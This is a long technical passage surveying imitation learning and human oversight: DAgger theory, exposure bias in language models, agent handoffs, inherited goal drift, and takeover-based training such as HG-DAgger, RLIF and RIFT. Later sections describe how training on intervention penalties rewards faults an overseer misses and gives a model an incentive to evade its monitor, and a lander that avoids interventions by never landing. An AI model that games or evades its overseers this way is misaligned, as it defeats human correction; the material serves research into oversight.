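An expert who labels one state per attempt does much less work than one who labels 50, but counting whole attempts misses this possible saving. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analysed a version of DAgger that asks for one label per attempt, assuming a realisable, deterministic expert. Suppose a live label takes C times as much effort as one step of a recorded demonstration. Their guarantee is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/u, where R is the maximum reward and u is the most reward that one mistake can lose. If R is 50 and u is 2, the guarantee favours live labels when each takes much less than 25 times the effort of a demonstration step. On a pass-or-fail task where one mistake can turn a certain pass into a certain failure, R/u is 1 and the advantage disappears. In four simulated robot tasks of 1,000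 steps each, Li and Zhang's method often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

The case for interaction is stronger when the learner cannot represent the expert, for instance because it is a smaller model or has less information. More demonstrations then can't eliminate the learner's errors, and it matters where the remaining ones occur. Spencer and colleagues distinguish two such situations. In the first, the expert sometimes visits each state that the learner reaches, and no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert (this C differs from Li and Zhang's). Cloning's extra cost is then at most CuTε. With C = 10 and u = 1, this bound is 5 in the earlier example, compared with 0.5 for DAgger. In the second, the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The quadratic bound then returns, and only further access to the expert can remove it. *When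 Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, a 2026 paper on imitation theory, reports that later work found a coverage term like C to be unavoidable for offline methods when the learner cannot represent the expert.

DAgger does not fully fix this mismatch. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories with the smallest distance the learner could have achieved. They proved that the ratio between the two can grow in proportion to T for any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses, including the losses that online methods use. An estimator that compares whole trajectories avoids this growth in principle, but it needs an impractical amount of computation.

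Zhang and colleagues reply that distance from the expert can be the wrong measure, because a student may write very differently from the expert and still get the right answers. They also show that interaction can help even in single-step tasks, where errors cannot accumulate. Suppose an expert nearly always solves a problem by a method too hard for the student, and only occasionally by an easy one. A fixed set of solutions will contain few examples the student can use. If the student proposes its own solutions, the expert's scores can steer it to the best of those it can produce. The proof requires the expert's preferences to track the true reward among those solutions. In the experiments, students trained on fixed solutions from outside their model family fell well short of the expert.

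The case for asking the expert about the learner's own states is also stronger when the expert makes random slips. If each action has a 5% chance of being a slip, only 7.7% of 50-step demonstrations are free of them, and at 20% the figure is about one in 70,000. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that matching the slip-free expert from demonstrations alone can take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Asking the same unreliable expert about the learner's own states takes only polynomially many attempts, because the learner can compare answers state by state and doesn't need a whole attempt to be free of slips.

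The log-loss guarantee is also poorly suited to robots that choose from a continuous range of actions, because a steering policy will almost always differ from the expert by some fraction of a degree, whereas a text model can reproduce an expert's word exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes errors that grow exponentially with T. This happens even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations, and demonstrations with enough natural variation can remove the problem. For some unstable systems, however, no offline method works.

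### What an overseer would have to supply

DAgger needs an expert to say what to do in every state the agent visits, including states the expert would never have reached. An overseer who intervenes only at step 4 of a ten-step trajectory has labelled one state, and the lack of an intervention at the other nine does not count as a label.

Intervening also changes which states occur. When an overseer stops the overwrite, the agent never faces a ruined test file, so nobody shows it how to recover from one. DAgger deals with this by reducing the expert's share of the actions towards zero while continuing to collect labels. Even if the expert acts at only 1% of steps, chosen at random, 39% of 50-step attempts contain at least one expert action. Overseers take over just as things go wrong, rather than at random, which removes the states where the agent most needs answers if it will later work alone.

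The expert's answers in those states have to be good, with no more than occasional mistakes in any one state. Sriraman and colleagues' result covers an expert like this, but not an overseer who is always wrong about one kind of situation, such as a reviewer who never recognises a test that checks for the wrong month. Asking that reviewer again only produces the same wrong label.

People also find this form of supervision difficult. According to Spencer and colleagues, a human expert must give rapid control inputs without seeing their effects, because the learner is steering. Executing the expert's actions some of the time doesn't solve this. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between expert and learner makes the system oscillate, which makes good corrections harder to give. Human-gated variants of DAgger let the expert decide when to take over and for how long,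 but they collect fewer labels in the states that follow an uncorrected mistake.

Finally, the bad states must be safe to visit. The racing game put the kart back on the track after each fall, and a coding agent can ruin a test file in a disposable copy of the project. But it would be too dangerous to let a real car leave the road repeatedly so that an expert could label what it should do next.

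## How models behave after their own mistakes or another author's text

The theory behind DAgger describes what can go wrong when a policy leaves the states it trained on. It doesn't show how often this happens to language models, which train on vast amounts of text and may have seen mistakes much like their own. Researchers have tested this by changing a model's prefix and measuring how well the model continues. Some found almost no effect in ordinary prose. Agents are more vulnerable, but how much their performance suffers depends on whether the prefix is merely unfamiliar, contains errors, or was written to pursue a goal that the model was not given.

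### Human prefixes and the model's own

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) argues that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after human text than after its own. To test this, the researchers trained a Transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue articles from prefixes of 20 to 60 words, written either by people or by the model. Human prefixes improved automatic quality scores by about 1% at most, and the gap did not grow with prefix length. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations an average of 3.61 after 60 human-written words and 3.59 after 60 model-written words.

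To measure errors in single predictions, He et al. needed a source whose true word probabilities they knew, so they used a second model in place of human writers. The learner's predictions were 1–3% further from the true probabilities after its own prefixes than after the source's, and almost 90% further after prefixes with shuffled words. But the damage from a shuffled prefix faded as the learner kept writing. He et al. called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops errors from accumulating.

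They also doubted that maximum-likelihood training, which is teacher forcing with a log loss, is biased at all. As with cloned demonstrations, the losses for single words add up to a loss for the whole text. Averaged over the data, that total is lowest when the distribution the model writes from matches the data's. To have a large exposure bias, a model would have to write more often the openings after which it predicts badly. The researchers built a toy model whose error was 1.8 times as large on its own prefixes as on real ones, but only by making it start 90% of its texts with a letter that starts half of the real ones. Maximum likelihood works against this, because the openings a model learns to write often are also the ones it has been trained to continue.

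This argument describes what training aims for, and a real model falls short of it. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded that errors do accumulate and make generated text worse, and that perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's predictions, fails to capture this. *DistillLens* (2026), which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, still uses a version of their measure:

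```
excess error = ( R(l) − l·ε(l) ) / ( l·ε(l) )
```

R(l) is the student's total divergence from the teacher over l words when the student writes its own prefixes, and ε(l) is the average divergence per word when the teacher writes them. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of divergence. The measures He and colleagues used have an upper limit, but the divergence in R(l) and ε(l) has none, so it can become very large when the student gives almost no probability to a word the teacher would probably write.

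Exposure bias is clearer outside ordinary text generation. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) accepts that it may be minor in text, but measures a considerable loss of quality in a model that generates audio. *MemDLM* (2026) finds that exposure bias rises steeply in language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words.

### Unfamiliar text

Text by another author does not necessarily make a model perform worse. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the last turn of conversations that another of the nine had begun. On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching models changed success rates by between −8 and +13 points compared with a model continuing its own conversation. The change was statistically significant in only 18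 of the 72 pairings, and most of those were improvements. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the earlier turns for the much weaker GPT-5-nano. Some of that gain came from Sonnet's better work in the earlier turns, which also affected the score.

Changing the style of a model's reasoning can reduce its accuracy even when the content stays correct. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models partway through correct reasoning, changed the text and let them continue. The models usually recovered even from random characters or a false mathematical fact, although such noise could lengthen their reasoning by more than 200%. A faithful paraphrase made the reasoning shorter but less accurate. The paraphrase removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which often precede a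 correction.

Irrelevant text can also worsen a model's performance, even if it contains no mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to process records one by one while keeping count of them. Adding a block of irrelevant content before each step made it lose count in every run, but had little effect on how it handled each record.

The largest test of coding agents suggests that the quality of inherited text matters more than its unfamiliarity. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switched models partway through real bug-fixing tasks. The new model always started with the files as its predecessor had left them, and saw the whole earlier trajectory, a summary of it, or none of it. The table omits the summary results because their success rates were within three points of those with the whole trajectory.

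| Tasks solved | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model sees the whole trajectory | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| New model sees only the files | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| New model does the whole task alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |

Opus and Sol, the stronger models, did worse when they could read the weaker model's trajectory, while the weaker models did better with the stronger model's trajectory. Sol lost 16.2 points by taking over from Luna instead of working alone, and recovered 12 of them when it saw only the files, so Luna's text did more harm than its edits. Opus lost 10 points by taking over from Haiku and recovered only 3.2 when it saw only the files, which suggests that Haiku's edits were the larger problem. Reading the full trajectory also raised the cost of a task from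 $0.72 with Opus alone to $1.61 when Opus took over from Haiku.

Discarding the history, however, forces the successor to rediscover what its predecessor learned. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), which covers 6,120 takeovers among three families of open models, successors needed fewer steps in all nine pairings when they could read the predecessor's trajectory. Notes preserved most of that reduction. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, likewise found that a structured summary of the work so far helped most of the six models they tested to continue it.

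A model can also fail to build on good text from a stronger author. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, chose mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight tries, and started its reasoning with the first 20–80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the problems common to all the models, none solved more than 9.2%, even when the help came from the model that had supplied their training examples. On average, 18.6% of the excerpts already contained the correct answer, which the models sometimes rejected. Luna probably gained more from Sol because it could solve most of the coding tasks alone and also inherited Sol's edits.

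A language-model overseer also has to read unfamiliar text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes a "reversed exposure bias" in teacher models that supervise text written by their students.

### Text that contains errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of earlier errors with a very simple task. The model had a dictionary that gave each word a number. Each turn, it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. They kept the format the same, so unfamiliar style could not explain any difference. They counted turn 100 as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

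The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate with long histories, and the largest had near-perfect accuracy at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct. But errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of large models, even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

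Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation. Another possible reason they give is that these models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped models that did not reason first.

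Reasoning protects a model much less when the misleading text is inside the reasoning. In a second test, Li and Goyal took problems that all 15 models could solve every time and inserted the opening fifth of a model's reasoning about a different problem. The models then solved an average of 74.9% of the mathematics problems and 59.1% of the coding problems. Being good at mathematics did not help. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest ordinary score, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, whereas the small Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Distractions at the start did the most harm, and most models improved noticeably if they could keep their opening paragraph, which usually restates the problem. The models in von Recum and colleagues' test may have done better because most of the changes affected only one step.

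These tests inserted errors from outside. When a model makes its own errors, its chance of recovering seems to depend on how far the attempt has gone. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took ten prefixes of increasing length from each failed attempt by Qwen3-4B at competition mathematics and continued each prefix 16 times. In the attempts shown as examples, continuations from early prefixes often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. An overseer who steps in after that point may need to discard some of the agent's reasoning as well as correct the latest step.

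Models may also be worse at correcting an error if it appears to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors in a model's own output and in outside input, and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in the model's own output. Making the model write a correction marker, such as "Wait", reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct errors that they otherwise left uncorrected. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the 64.5% figure comes from 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length.

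Evidence from ordinary agent runs is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. It also warns that task difficulty may explain part of such patterns, because a hard task can cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

### Text that pursues another goal

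A history can mislead a model even if it contains no mistakes. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit while managing a simulated investment fund for 15 steps, then rewrote the instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Their earlier actions had been correct, and they had written the history themselves, so neither errors nor unfamiliar text can explain this. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately, and Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in most runs.

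The researchers also tested whether a model would adopt another agent's goal. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to protect the environment, but GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning moved further from the profit goal. Sonnet and Gemini with reasoning usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

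Some of this drift may not be imitation, because the new models inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments as well as its text, and the drift score depended on everything the fund held. In a related test, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental ones. Telling GPT-5-mini explicitly that the goal applied to existing holdings corrected its behaviour. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the models only had to sort a queue of patients. There, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted under pressure.

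A short intervention can sometimes restore the original goal. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B gradually stopped following a word limit when given conflicting style instructions, then followed it again as soon as a reminder restated the rules.

### Practice at recovering

Supervised training on examples of corrections does not reliably teach a model to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of mathematics problems at first, but only 41.4% after being asked to revise its answers. After the fine-tuning on paired answers described earlier, the model solved 52.4% at first and 54.2% after revision. During training, it became steadily better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model, but much worse at correcting its own new answers, because the training examples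 contained mistakes it no longer made. It also learned to change its answers very little when revising them.

The proposed remedy, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts that the model wrote itself. The first stage rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, to prevent the model from learning to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improvement between them. On mathematics, SCoRe raised the change in score from first to second attempt by 15.6 points, from a loss to a gain.

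Later methods also start from the model's own failures. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, add the opening of a failed attempt to the prompt and train the model to reach a valid solution from there. *Self-ReSET* (2026) starts reinforcement learning from a model's own unsafe reasoning, which made the model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safety training.

Li and Goyal found that training only on successful attempts can pass on a teacher's weakness even when those attempts don't show it. They trained small models on correct solutions from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B did about as well as the others on ordinary problems, but they inherited its poor recovery from misleading text. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap in recovery. Li and Goyal suggest, but have not directly tested, that this happened because reinforcement learning includes failed attempts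 and rewards recovery from them. A coding agent trained only on repaired trajectories gets no practice at this kind of recovery, even if the repairs are good.

### Repairing the record without repairing the files

Leaving an error in the history can make an agent more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small agents repeated a failed command word for word in 19% of cases after the failure appeared in their history, though none of them would have written it as their most likely next command beforehand. Deleting the failure doesn't solve this. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) summarises experiments in which small models repeated the failed command most often when retrying from a clean history, which gives a model no reason to choose differently. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase in repetition.

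Deleting a mistake is riskier still if it has changed something outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 planning tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue for an event. They edited the history but left the wrong value in place, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

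| What the history contained | Remaining targets correct |
|---|---|
| The error, unedited | 50.1% |
| The error and a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| The error and a note identifying it and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had already saved it | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but only the note said that the model still had to make the change. The note also looked like a message from a user, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the note being true. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database change had really happened. When it had not, the task completion rate was 28.5% after a message reporting success and 45.4% after one reporting failure. When the change had happened, the rates were 48.9% after a success message and 38.5% after a failure message.

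In the ten-step example, the overseer stopped the overwrite before it ran, so a history that shows only the correct edit accurately reflects the files. If the overwrite had already run, the agent couldn't tell from the same history that the test file was ruined. The overseer would then have to restore the file, or leave the mistake in the history with a note on what still needs repair.

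## Human takeovers in driving and robot control

A car or a robot arm keeps moving while its overseer thinks, whereas an overseer can pause a coding agent and study its files before deciding what to change. DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner reaches. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why human drivers do this badly.

People steer by feedback from how the car responds to them, which they don't get while the learner is driving. If control switches at random between the person and the learner, the car follows only some of the person's movements, which feels like a delay in the steering. Drivers often overcorrect when they feel a delay, and their habits can change over time. The labels then record how a person struggles with an unresponsive car, which the learner should not copy.

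### Letting the person decide when to take over

In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges that the car is in an unsafe situation. The person then takes the controls, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the person's actions during these takeovers become training data:

```
g(x) = 1 if the person judges state x unsafe, otherwise 0
new data = all pairs (o, a) from steps where g(x) = 1
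```

Here a is the person's action and o is what the learner could observe at that step. The person responds to the full state x, which may include information missing from o. As in DAgger, the developer then retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

Suppose a robot arm has 40 steps to fit a peg into a hole. It carries the peg towards the hole in steps 1 to 10, then tilts it in steps 11 to 14 and is about to jam it. A person takes over for steps 15 to 24, straightens the peg and lines it up. The robot finishes in steps 25 to 40. DAgger would collect 40 labels from this attempt, including the right action at step 11, when the tilt began. HG-DAgger collects ten, for steps 15 to 24, and doesn't train on the other 30 steps, so it doesn't treat the person's silence as approval. But DAgger's guarantee depends on the learner's error across all the states it reaches, and ten labels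 from one kind of situation can't measure that.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each learner started with a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner drove more of the time, and the researchers suspect that the driver's labels had become worse. They also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy had no departures or collisions. There was too little driving to draw statistical conclusions.

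The takeovers also helped to predict where the policy would fail. The learner was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the driver stepped in. They set a danger threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times as high when the car started in a state where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in one where it was below.

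Human gating needs someone who watches constantly and reacts quickly. In robot-gated methods, the robot asks for help instead. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request a takeover when its networks disagree strongly or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The supervisor limits how often it can ask. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better on their own task.

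### Takeovers that start late or last too long

If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car would hit a tree, the learner sees how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that late takeovers occurred naturally when people supervised a simulated car. Sometimes the person didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

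To measure how much late takeovers hurt performance, the researchers used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three sets of takeovers, equal in size but with different delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Late takeovers do even more damage if the learner treats the absence of a takeover as approval. Spencer and colleagues had earlier proposed penalising the states just before a takeover and rewarding states that led to no takeover. When Zhu and colleagues tried this on a simulated highway with delayed takeovers, many of the states the policy learned to prefer were already part of a mistake. The policy crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85% of tests for HG-DAgger.

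In Zhu and colleagues' own method, the person rates how late each takeover was on a four-point scale. If a tolerant overseer stepped in during one stretch of driving, and an equally tolerant or stricter one did not step in during another, the first stretch was probably worse. They trained a cost function on such comparisons and used it to penalise the policy's actions, including in states without expert labels. The failure rate on the highway fell to 34%, or to 58% with less accurate ratings. At a simulated junction the improvement was much smaller, from a 45% failure rate with HG-DAgger to 40%.

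People can also hand control back too late. *AutoIntervene* (2026) reports that when operators switch manually, the recordings often include extra steps after the robot has recovered, which dilute the useful corrections. Its automatic switch returns control once the robot's state and proposed action again resemble the demonstrations. Across seven tasks, this gave a higher average success rate than letting the operator decide when to switch.

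### Learning from the decision to step in

All of these methods except Spencer and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' learn only from what the person does after taking over, so if the person controls the robot poorly, it learns from poor examples. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, therefore learns from the decision to take over and needs no task score. The reward is −1 for the transition just before a takeover and 0 for all others. In the peg example, the robot gets −1 at step 14 and 0 at the other 39 steps.

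RLIF uses an off-policy algorithm, so it also trains on the person's actions in steps 15 to 24, but it doesn't assume they are correct. Each gets a reward of 0, the same as any robot step that doesn't prompt a takeover.

The penalty affects earlier steps through a value function, which estimates the sum of future rewards, discounting each by how far away it is. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, and if no other takeover follows, the return is −1 from step 14, about −0.97 from step 11 and about −0.88 from step 1. A single attempt therefore barely distinguishes the tilt from the sound approach before it. Over many attempts, the value of the approach rises towards 0 if it usually leads to no takeover, while the value of tilting the peg stays close to −1.

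For this to work, takeovers have to be more likely when the robot does something bad. Luo and colleagues modelled the overseer as follows:

```
P(takeover in state s) = β        if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ
                         1 − β    otherwise
```

Here π(s) is the robot's action, π_exp(s) is what the overseer would do, and Q_ref is the overseer's judgement of how good an action is. The tolerance δ is how much worse the robot's action has to be than the overseer's before the overseer objects. The reliability β was typically 0.95 in the experiments, so the overseer misses 5% of the actions they should stop and interrupts 5% of those they should allow. The model separates judgement from skill, because someone may see that a peg is about to jam without being able to insert it by remote control.

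Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V_exp the value of the overseer's own policy, and V_ref the value of the policy behind the overseer's judgement. Luo and colleagues derived these limits on how far the learned policy can fall short of V*:

```
RLIF:     min( V* − V_ref , V* − V_exp ) + δε / (1 − γ)
DAgger:   V* − V_exp + δε / (1 − γ)
```

The discount factor is γ, and ε is the rate at which the learned policy's actions differ from the overseer's. For RLIF, ε is the higher of that rate and the rate at which they differ from the reference policy's. Suppose rewards for the real task lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible value is 100. Suppose also that the best policy is worth 90, the overseer's judgement 85 and the overseer's own performance 30. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the last term is 10, and the limit is 15 for RLIF and 70 for DAgger.

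This result needs strong assumptions. The overseer must follow the takeover rule in every state, with β above 0.5. The policy they judge by and the policy they act on must both be among those that best avoid takeovers, and the learner must find such a policy too. In the proof, the overseer also objects whenever the gap under either policy's value function is larger than δ. A lower limit doesn't prove that RLIF will do better on any particular task, so the comparison depends on experiments.

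### Clumsy hands and poor judgement

Luo and colleagues simulated overseers with different skill levels. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of a robotic hand turning a pen, and the score of a two-legged walker, where a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task and overseer's skill | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
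| Pen, about 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 35.7 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walker, about 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Walker, about 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 20.5 |
| Walker, about 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

With well-timed takeovers, RLIF far outperformed the weaker overseers, while the imitation methods usually got worse as the overseer's skill dropped. On a third task, a one-legged hopper, RLIF scored about 108 to 109 at every overseer skill level, while HG-DAgger fell from 80 to 25 as the overseer's skill dropped.

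When takeovers came at random, RLIF's average fell from 78 to 35 on the pen task and from 104 to 67 on the walker. It fell less on the hopper, from 109 to 91. Random takeovers carry no information about mistakes, so whatever the robot still learned must have come from another source, possibly the expert demonstrations that each learner started with.

RLIF can tolerate clumsy corrections much better than bad decisions about when to correct. The well-timed takeovers in the walker experiments came from an excellent judge, even when the overseer was bad at walking. Luo and colleagues tested worse judges separately. With the 20% overseer, the walker's score dropped from 103 to 67 when the judgement came from a mediocre policy, and to 34 when it came from a very poor one. Even 34 was better than HG-DAgger's 12 with the same overseer. With the 110% overseer, the poorest judge also lowered the score,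 from 109 to 79.

In two tests on a real robot arm, a person took over using a 3D mouse. The robot worked from camera images and started with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, it inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 trials. After seven rounds of practice at unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time. These results show that at least one human operator's timing was good enough for two short tasks. With only 20 trials, the perfect score on the peg is still consistent with a true success rate of about 83%.

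### Faults that never trigger a takeover

RLIF teaches a policy to avoid takeovers, which is the same as avoiding errors only if the overseer catches them. Since the highest reward is 0, a robot that scratches the peg unnoticed scores as well as one that inserts it perfectly. Training will favour the scratch if it comes with a lower chance of a takeover, for instance because the robot pushes harder and finishes sooner. This follows from the reward rule, but Luo and colleagues did not test faults the overseer couldn't see. A text model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it has a similar incentive to evade the monitor.

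In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with an overseer who stopped it only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF's policy learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

The researchers explain this by considering the set of policies that cause the fewest interventions. If the overseer objects to every departure from one correct policy, the set contains only that policy. But almost every policy is in the set when the overseer objects only to one bad action in one state, including many policies that never do the task. RLIF has no other basis for choosing among the policies in the set.

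Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations. The earlier policy roughly captures the task, and the interventions correct its mistakes. Landers trained with RIFT usually landed, but some crashed when the overseer monitored only horizontal motion, because neither the earlier policy nor the interventions provided information that ruled out crashing. RIFT also gained almost nothing when the earlier policy had learned only to avoid interventions.

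Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the interventions. RLIF's policy succeeded in 62% of attempts without a delay, 27% to 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and at most 2% with delays of 32 steps or more. RIFT's success rate stayed at 99% or above. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RLIF, because every intervention was an emergency stop that ended the attempt. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the overseer could take over for a while, and the learner trained on those steps too. Both studies simulated the overseer in these comparisons.

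Random misses are less harmful than consistent ones. If an overseer overlooks a fault with probability m each time, the average penalty for it shrinks from −1 to −(1 − m), but the fault is still penalised more than correct behaviour. In the lander test, RLIF's success rate fell from 66% with no misses to 31% when the overseer missed 80% of the faults, although the results varied widely between runs. RIFT still succeeded in 95% of attempts when the overseer missed 99% of the faults.

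Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they had missed the others at random, the average penalty would be −0.136, and an agent could still learn to avoid such commands given enough data. But if reviewers always approve a dangerous command that looks routine, the penalty for that command is 0, and the agent won't learn to avoid it however much data it gets.

### Crediting a success that needed help

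Many robots also receive a score for the task, usually a single success or failure at the end. As in the coding example, applying that score to every step misassigns credit. A success would reinforce the tilt in steps 11 to 14, and a later failure would count against the person's good correction.

In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule for these mixed attempts. They were training a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their system records who controlled the robot at each step. If nobody took over, every step is labelled with the attempt's outcome. If someone did, only the robot's steps after the last takeover get that label, because they show what the current policy can achieve from the situation it was given. The person's steps serve as demonstrations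 instead.

| Method | Steps 1–14 (robot) | Steps 15–24 (person) | Steps 25–40 (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Imitated | Not used |
| RLIF | Reward 0, then −1 at step 14 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
| One shared outcome | Success | Success | Success |
| Fang and colleagues | No outcome | Imitated | Success, weighted by progress |

With one shared outcome, 24 of the 40 steps get credit for a success that they either endangered or that belonged to the person. Under Fang and colleagues' rule, only the last 16 steps get credit. (Their system trains on overlapping stretches of up to 50 steps, so the step-by-step version is a simplification.)

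Those 16 steps don't all get equal credit. A second network, the critic, estimates the probability p that the robot will succeed from its current state, and how many more steps it will need. The policy then imitates each successful step with this weight, before rescaling:

```
weight = 1 + tanh( (1 − p)·A_v + p·A_e )
```

A_v is the change in the estimated log-odds of success, and A_e measures whether the step brought the robot closer to finishing than a normal step would. The weight depends mostly on whether the step improved the chances while success is doubtful, and mostly on speed once success is likely.

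Suppose that at step 30 the critic predicts 11 more steps, and that p stays at 0.9. If its next estimate is 10, the robot is on schedule, A_e is 0 and the weight is 1. If the next estimate is 9, A_e is 1 and the weight rises to 1.72. If the robot fumbles and the estimate rises to 12, A_e is −2 and the weight falls to 0.05. The attempt succeeds in all three cases, but training hardly reinforces the fumble.

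If the attempt fails, the critic still learns from steps 25 to 40 which states are unpromising, but those steps get a weight of 0 in policy training. The person's correction in steps 15 to 24 keeps its weight of 1, because the later failure isn't evidence against it. If the attempt succeeds, the correction also helps the critic learn how quickly a task can progress. Once the critic is reliable, an optional further stage applies the same progress weights to the person's steps.

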